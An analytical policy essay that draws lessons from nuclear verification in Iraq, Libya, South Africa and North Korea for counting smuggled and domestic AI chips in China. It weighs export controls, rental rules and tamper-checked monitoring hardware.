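After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but hid its biological program and kept some weapons back. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and materials. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents.

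*Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies that worked in Iraq, reports that inspectors could not establish how much nerve agent, anthrax or missile fuel Iraq had poured away, or when. Iraq had disguised its main biological weapons plant as a civilian one, and it admitted large-scale production of biological agents only in July 1995, after inspectors had gathered overwhelming evidence. A month later Hussein Kamal, the official who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and blamed him for the concealment.

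Iraq made further declarations, but inspectors had new doubts. Its 1996 missile declaration revealed purchases Iraq had never mentioned, and inspectors still thought it incomplete, according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002. That December, Iraq delivered an 11,807-page declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*. By March 2003, UNMOVIC had a database of about a million entries and a list of about 100 unresolved issues, grouped into 29 clusters.

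Iraq tried to replace the missing paperwork with physical evidence. It promised a method for measuring how much VX nerve gas and anthrax it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). It also began excavating a site where it had disposed of weapons in 1991. Blix, by then the head of UNMOVIC, called this a significant effort, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

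American inspectors then searched the country without needing anyone's permission. Charles Duelfer, who led the final stage of the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had not possessed militarily significant amounts of banned weapons between the two wars. According to PBS (2004), even this search was difficult because Saddam Hussein's government had been careful not to keep written records.

### How concealment led to a false accusation

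UNMOVIC had called the weapons unaccounted for, but the American and British governments asserted that Iraq had them. A joint estimate by American intelligence agencies in October 2002 concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

A 2006 CIA review of the agency's own mistake, published in part by the National Security Archive (2013), found that Iraq's statements had been mostly accurate from the end of 1995. Analysts had not seriously considered that possibility because Iraq had deceived them for so long. According to passages quoted by Time, Iraq's clumsy attempts to be more open seemed to confirm that it could hide evidence.

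In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented it as proof of concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study judged that Powell had misread the conversation, and the study used it as an example of Iraqi cooperation that backfired.

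The analysts' reasoning was defensible. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a government is hiding weapons, and another, who has caught it lying for years, thinks the chance is 80%. Both then learn that the records of destruction are missing. If the records would be missing whether or not the government was hiding weapons, the news should change neither estimate. The analysts' conclusions would still depend on the government's reputation.

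The war had causes besides concealment. A British memo from July 2002, also in the Archive's collection, recorded the view that Washington was fixing "intelligence and facts" around a policy of invasion. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had been deliberately vague about his weapons because he feared Iran. Iraq's earlier lies made the accusation believable, though a government that wanted a war could have found another reason for one. More than 4,800 American and allied soldiers and untold thousands of Iraqis died in the war.

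The same thing could happen with chips. If a Chinese company truthfully said that it had thrown away 3,000 burned-out smuggled H100s, it would have no proof, and American officials would remember the false papers from Malaysia. If Washington wrongly concluded that China was running a covert project, it might restart its own training and end the halt.

Kelley's first lesson from the three countries he worked in is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it. For a chip census, that would mean keeping every dead chip, with its serial number, until an inspector has recorded it. China could order this long before any agreement, at little cost.

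### Libya: what the suppliers revealed

Libya bought much of its nuclear program from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and obtained bomb designs, according to Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004). In late 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, it disclosed the program and gave it up. Western intelligence agencies had been following its dealings with Khan, but Kelley writes that the bomb drawings surprised all of them.

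In 2004 the United States and Britain removed what was left of Libya's program, while the IAEA checked the country's account of how it had begun. Libya first said it had decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with Khan's help, but members of his network told the IAEA something different. In 2007 and 2008 Libya supplied a new timeline that put the first contact about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

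Libya left things out of its declaration even after deciding to disclose its nuclear program. Its officials may have forgotten them, or may have had something to protect. Inspectors corrected the account by asking the sellers, who belonged to A.Q. Khan's network. The sellers had less reason to stay silent by then, because Khan had confessed on Pakistani television and the network had collapsed.

The IAEA (2008) listed the questions that were still open in 2004, including how Libya had acquired its uranium gas and what role the network had played. By September 2008, almost five years after the process began, the IAEA had finished its investigation and moved to routine inspections. World Nuclear News' *Non-proliferation dominates as IAEA looks to the future* reports that the IAEA's director general praised Libya's "unrestricted and prompt access" but remained worried about electronic copies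 of sensitive information.

Libya is the closest of the four cases to chip smuggling, because it obtained controlled goods through middlemen and false trails. Its case suggests that dealers could supply much of what the official records lack. Ting-Wei Sun's plea agreement in the Supermicro case already requires him to give prosecutors information if they want it. But Libya relied on one main network, while estimates of China's gray market assume dozens of sellers, many of whom may have kept no customer lists. Prosecuting dealers to get information from them would also undercut an amnesty that promised not to prosecute them.

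### Cooperation, records and time

| Country | Cooperation | Evidence that survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Extensive from 1991 | Plant records from the mid-1970s onward, few weapons documents | IAEA accepted the figure for bomb-grade uranium in 1993 |
| North Korea | Partial, then refused in 1993 | Samples of plutonium and waste | Still unverified in 2022 |
| Iraq | Poor for years, extensive in 2003 | Few records of what it destroyed | Settled in 2004, after an invasion |
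| Libya | Extensive from late 2003 | Equipment, documents and suppliers' accounts | Routine inspections from 2008 |

All four governments had kept secrets, so secrecy alone cannot explain why two counts succeeded and two failed. Cooperation and surviving evidence explain more of the difference. South Africa cooperated, and its evidence survived. Iraq eventually cooperated too, but it lacked the records to settle the questions about its chemical and biological weapons. Whether Iraq had a nuclear program was easier to judge, and Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA could thoroughly document that it had none.

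Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The factors are also hard to separate, because South Africa and Libya had already decided to give up their weapons when they let inspectors in, so they had nothing left to hide and could cooperate easily. Their success is therefore weak evidence about a government that wants to keep a covert project, which would behave more like North Korea.

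The cases also involve governments that hid their own programs. None shows what happens when private companies hide goods from a government that is honestly trying to count them, which is one of the more likely situations in China. In that situation, inspectors would have the help of the police and tax offices, which they lacked in Iraq and North Korea.

### How chips differ from uranium

Inspectors caught North Korea's incomplete declaration because uranium and plutonium keep traces of how they were processed. A chip keeps no comparable trace. An H100 used to train a forbidden model last year looks the same as one used to answer customer questions, and a swab from an empty server room will not show that 5,000 chips once stood there.

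Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Chips are also small but give off a lot of heat. Nuclear waste, however, stays where it is. North Korea had to bury its waste and plant trees on top, and the site was still suspicious two years after the declared operation. A cluster gives off heat only while it runs, so its owner can switch it off when inspectors arrive in the province and truck it away before they reach the building.

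Chips are easier to count than uranium. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, and errors in those measurements are why South Africa's figures did not match at first. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so matching them to a list involves no measurement error, though a false label can still deceive whoever reads it. Sellers also have records from the beginning. Nvidia knows how many H100s it made, whereas in Libya the IAEA had to reconstruct the sellers' records from what smugglers remembered.

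China's own chips are closer to the South African case. Outsiders have no sales ledger for Huawei's Ascend chips, but a chip factory, like an enrichment plant, keeps records of what went in, what came out and how much it threw away. Inspectors could use those records to calculate how many chips the factory could have made, and compare the result with the number China declared. This would require Beijing to have kept the records and to hand them over.

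### Applying nuclear methods to undeclared chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest nuclear verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, though each has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. An older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it because Iraq had come close to a bomb despite inspections. The newer system's record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody has discovered.

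To find undeclared sites, nuclear inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which they combine with their own information before investigating. Baker distinguishes detecting attempts to get cutting-edge chips to an undeclared location from detecting attempts to house them there. The closest nuclear method for the first problem is monitoring purchases, and for the second it is following up tips. Once smugglers have delivered the chips, it is too late to catch them in transit, so inspectors can only check sales records and search for buildings.

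Baker expects that if governments prepare, verifying AI agreements will be no harder than verification they have managed before. Preparing includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and building a limited verification system that governments can expand quickly. Almost all countries already tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing data center addresses would be a smaller concession. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections.

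These conclusions apply to large-scale training on specialized chips with built-in checking mechanisms. The smuggled H100s and B200s have no such mechanisms, and the calculations do not cover searching for clusters of a few hundred chips.

The nuclear comparison also overstates how much time inspectors would have. According to Baker, the secret weapons programs that the older system missed all came to light, or ended, before they produced a bomb. South Africa, which had not yet joined the NPT, needed eight years to go from approved research to a first device. A program that slow gives inspectors many chances to notice it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could pass a ceiling of 10^24 operations in three days and a ceiling of 10^26 in 11 months, which is about half the time the IAEA took to check South Africa's uranium with the government's help.

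## Would China's chips be easier to count without export controls?

American chips in China would probably be easier to count if Chinese companies had always been free to buy them, because the sellers' records would name the real buyers. But China would also have far more of them. Which effect matters more depends partly on how much of the smuggling the controls caused.

### Did the controls cause the smuggling?

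The order of events suggests that export controls led to the smuggling. The United States barred sales of the H100 to China in October 2022, but smuggling seems to have stayed small for another year, while Chinese companies could still buy the H800. Smuggling grew quickly after the October 2023 rule stopped those sales. It seems to have depended on how far the best chip a Chinese company could legally import lagged behind the best one a smuggler could offer.

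| Period | Best lawful chip | Best smuggled chip | Lawful chip's 8-bit speed as a share of the smuggled one's | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | H100 | 100% | Small |
| 2024 | H20 | H100 | 15% | About 140,000 to 170,000 chips |
| April to July 2025 | None | B200 | 0% | At least $1 billion in three months |
| 2026 | H200, in small numbers | B300 | About 40% | Unknown |

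The H20 was also expensive for its speed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100e, or $82,000 per H100e. A smuggled H100 cost $37,500 to $50,000, based on a list price of about $25,000 and a gray-market markup of 50% to 100%. This comparison understates the H20's value for running models, because it has fast memory, but a company that wanted to train a model had good reason to buy smuggled chips instead.

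Gray-market demand also seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch AI does not know whether the gray market recovered. If it did, some of the later smuggling was a response to Chinese policy.

However, demand for AI chips was rising everywhere over the same period. Smugglers also needed time to find suppliers, and journalists only began to investigate smuggling seriously in 2024. In the Supermicro case, the B200 shipments began in April 2025, the same month the H20 ban took effect, so either the new chip or the ban could explain the surge.

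The published estimates cannot separate these causes. Epoch AI divided its 2024 total among the quarters in proportion to H100 production, and it assumed that dealers were larger during the H20 ban. Its quarterly figures would therefore rise with demand and with the ban, regardless of what smugglers did.

Still, rising demand explains only why Chinese companies wanted more chips. French and Japanese companies also wanted more, and they could order them from Nvidia in their own names. The controls are the obvious reason Chinese buyers needed shell companies, at least until Beijing added its own restrictions.

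### Three policies compared

The table gives rough estimates of how much AI compute China would have had at the end of 2025 under three policies. It leaves out Chinese-made chips and starts from ChinaTalk's medians of 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips.

| Policy | American compute in China | Share with a sales record that names the real buyer | Goodwill for inspections |
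|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls, with no H20 sales | 690,000 H100e or more | A third or less | Lowest in Beijing |
| Controls with licensed or permitted sales, roughly what happened | 910,000 H100e | About half | Limited |
| Free sale | 1.9 million to 4 million H100e | Nearly all | Highest in Beijing, but Washington would have less to offer |

The first row subtracts the 220,000 H100e of H20s and assumes that smuggling would have been at least as large without them. The low figure for free sale adds the 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, assuming they would have bought those chips and installed them at home. The high figure assumes that China would have bought a fifth of the 20.2 million H100e produced worldwide. The entries in the goodwill column are judgments.

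A census after years of free sale would probably leave fewer chips hidden. Suppose that 20% of smuggled chips and 1% of openly sold ones go undeclared. The 1% is the share of sales that cannot be traced in the Plan A scenario, and the 20% is a guess. Under the policy that actually applied, the hidden stock would be:

452,000 × 0.20 + 460,000 × 0.01 ≈ 95,000 H100e

Under free sale, the missing compute would be between 19,000 and 40,000 H100e. Free sale would lose its advantage if more than about 5% of the openly sold chips went missing from a stock of 1.9 million H100e, or more than about 2.4% from a stock of 4 million.

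This calculation treats hiding as the choice of individual owners. A government that wanted a covert project could take a tenth of the stock, which would be 400,000 of 4 million H100e, compared with 45,000 if it took a tenth of the smuggled chips. With open sales, Nvidia's ledger would list the missing chips and their buyers, so Beijing would find it harder to deny that the chips existed. But the United States would have less time to react, because in Gan's model a country with as much compute as the leader catches up much sooner after the leader stops.

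The United States also cannot bring about free sale on its own, because China has limited purchases of American chips since the summer of 2025. A company that broke those limits would have had reason to hide its purchases even if American law had allowed them.

### What a sales record leaves out

Lawful sales are easier to count than smuggled ones, but ChinaTalk's estimate of them still has a range of 175,000 H100e, mostly because of the A100s sold before the controls. The controls made later lawful sales easier to count, because Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for Chinese buyers.

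Free sale would have removed that advantage. If outsiders' estimates were then as uncertain, in percentage terms, as ChinaTalk's estimate of lawful imports, their range would be about 700,000 H100e wide for a stock of 1.9 million and 1.5 million wide for a stock of 4 million. ChinaTalk's current ranges for lawful and smuggled chips add up to a range about 1.3 million wide. So analysts working from published accounts might not know much more under free sale than they do now. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's ledger would learn much more, because it would list the real buyers.

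Even an accurate sales figure does not show where the chips went. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter to October 2026. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, twice the number that Grunewald thinks had entered the mainland by November. The price is uncertain, but some of the remaining chips are probably in Hong Kong or in data centers abroad, since most of the chips the United States approved had to stay outside the mainland.

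Licenses add some of the missing information. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, their conditions include checks on customers and remote access. Applicants also have to say who will use the chips remotely. But Tang and Tran expect these terms to be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where a buyer can move them or use a shell company to hide who benefits. A license file would still give census-takers a first owner to visit, which they lack for most smuggled chips.

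Unclear rules also leave gaps in the count. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licenses for about a year. A source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favors strong controls, blames a gap in the rules. Feith (2026) writes in *AI and the American Dream* that the Trump administration stopped enforcing an earlier worldwide rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. BIS, however, says the license requirement had applied since 2023. Buyers who thought they were acting lawfully would have had no reason to falsify anything, yet nobody has published a count of these chips.

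Enforcing the controls uncovers hidden stocks of chips, but this restores only some of the information that a census loses to smuggling. American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities have all opened inquiries into the possible diversion of servers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report. Without the controls, nobody would have investigated Megaspeed, but there would also have been little reason to divert servers that Chinese customers could buy openly.

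### Effects on Chinese chipmaking

Controls may also increase the number of chips missing from American sales records by encouraging China to make more of its own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued to a House committee that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run (Chan 2026). Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market.

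Feith disagrees about the cause. China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls, and its drive for self-reliance predates the chip rules. He thinks relaxing the controls would in effect subsidize Chinese chipmaking. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, adds that China's main chip programs and state investment fund began years before the controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply the controls restrict.

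Chan's market figures do not settle the question, because the Chinese share would have risen even if Chinese factories had made no more chips. Washington blocked Nvidia's best products, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. Feith's examples show that China can build an industry without export controls, but they are weak evidence of how fast it would have built this one.

Even a modest effect would matter to a census. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 904,000 H100e of its own chips. If the controls were responsible for a quarter of them, that would be 226,000 H100e, half of ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled stock.

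Outsiders know little about China's current chip production. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 chips. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. The two Huawei figures are consistent only if each 950PR is at most about half as fast as an H100, or if Huawei misses its target.

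Inspectors could get better numbers from factory records, but there may be many factories. Feith cites reports that dozens of plants make restricted chips for Huawei, and Chan says that Chinese manufacturers hope to raise advanced production fivefold within one or two years. Controls on chipmaking machines also force Chinese factories to print fine circuits in repeated passes with older equipment, which ruins more of the chips. To estimate a factory's output, an inspector has to know what share of its chips worked as well as how much silicon went in. If that share could be anything from 30% to 60%, the estimate varies by a factor of two.

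Letting Nvidia sell its chips freely in China would not remove that problem, because the United States could still restrict the machines. It also would not shut the factories that China has already built.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are some of the easiest to count. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a $1.2 billion deal between Tencent and a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, and about 2,300 chips in Indonesia that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used remotely. The renter, the country and the number of chips are public in both cases. In the Supermicro case, by contrast, the number of smuggled chips is still uncertain by a factor of five, even after a criminal investigation.

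The new rule puts this arrangement at risk. According to Morrison Foerster, operators have to count the combined compute of linked data centers toward the threshold of about 760 H100e. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users and provides for case-by-case review of license applications.

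Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips could buy smuggled ones, turn to Huawei or do less computing. Tang and Tran warned in February that tighter cloud rules could increase smuggling. If Chinese companies replaced a tenth of the 1.03 million H100e they rent with smuggled chips, smugglers would have to supply about 100,000 H100e more, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates they delivered in 2025. Census takers would then have to search China for compute that they could have found on a register in Malaysia or Japan.

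So far there is evidence of lost access but none of a move to smuggled chips:

- Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
- Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to postpone its next flagship model until 2027. American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers had already delayed it.
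- The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Data centers in Asia are looking for American customers, and the head of the price-tracking company Liquid Compute said they were "trying to broker it into the US", as Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported.

Rents would probably fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but the 7% drop could have other causes. The rule had been in force for just over two weeks by early December, and existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licenses. Any effect on smuggling would probably take months to appear.

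The rule could also improve records of the chips that stay abroad, because data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Some Chinese companies may respond by renting through intermediaries. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted noted that a customer could split one large job among about ten clusters, so a threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. These tactics are a smaller problem for a census than smuggling, because Malaysian inspectors could still count every server in the building even if a tenant's false name hid who was using the chips.

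Chinese companies may also rent chips inside the United States. Tan predicted this would happen if Washington restricted only foreign data centers, and the November rule is aimed at those. Rentals in the United States would be the best outcome for the count, since American inspectors could enter the buildings. A bill that has passed the House would extend export-control law to those rentals as well.

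### Leverage for inspections, or an obstacle to them

Scher and Thiergart see the controls as a foundation for verification because they keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join a verification agreement. Anthropic argues more broadly that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It thinks that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a close race would discourage both governments from slowing down for safety.

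The lead would clearly help with a joint halt in one way, because the United States could tolerate discovering cheating later. It is less clear that the lead would persuade Beijing to sign. Chinese leaders might see a freeze while they are far behind as a way to make the American lead permanent. Anthropic does not discuss a halt or inspections in its argument.

The controls also give the United States something to trade. Tan reports that the Trump administration secured Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export rules. But chips are awkward to offer in exchange for a halt, since every extra chip in China could be used to break the agreement. The United States could avoid this by licensing sales only to declared and inspected data centers, which would reward companies for appearing on the register.

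Critics doubt that pressure produces cooperation. When Washington extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted rare earth exports, and the two governments then agreed to a one-year truce. Tan sets out both sides of the argument and expects some limits on cloud access eventually, but notes that Washington can use the cloud restriction as a threat only once. He adds that cloud rentals may let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and that the agencies may lose this access if those customers leave. Tang and Tran think each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own compute, which reduces American influence over China.

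Talks have continued despite the controls, and the September 2026 summit produced a safety channel but no major breakthrough. The effort to keep relations calm may also have weakened enforcement. The Associated Press reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government gave up some information about missing chips in return for goodwill.

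### The backdoor dispute and monitoring hardware

At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider locate, control or disable it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

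Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint does not show how worried it was. But the feature it objected to is close to one that a census might use. Inspectors, like export enforcement officials, would want each chip to confirm where it is. Nvidia says it cannot use its location software to switch a chip off, but Chinese officials would have to take its word for that or test it themselves. If Congress requires location reports to catch smugglers, a later request to use them in a census will look like more export enforcement.

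Some Americans are suspicious of Chinese hardware too. Feith wants the United States to keep Chinese power equipment and optical parts out of its AI data centers, because somebody could manipulate them remotely. American operators would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese monitoring device there.

A joint census could rely less on either country's chips by using separate devices, such as power meters and network taps, that both sides had examined. One country could build 100 devices and let the other pick 20 at random to take apart before the rest are installed. If five of the 100 had been altered, the chance of picking at least one would be about 68%. A flaw in the design would be in every device, so the examiners would only have to recognize it. Either country could refuse a device that failed inspection, whereas China cannot easily replace hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that its companies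 depend on.

Many smuggled chips would need separate devices anyway. As of February 2026, Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and much of what smugglers delivered in 2024 was older.
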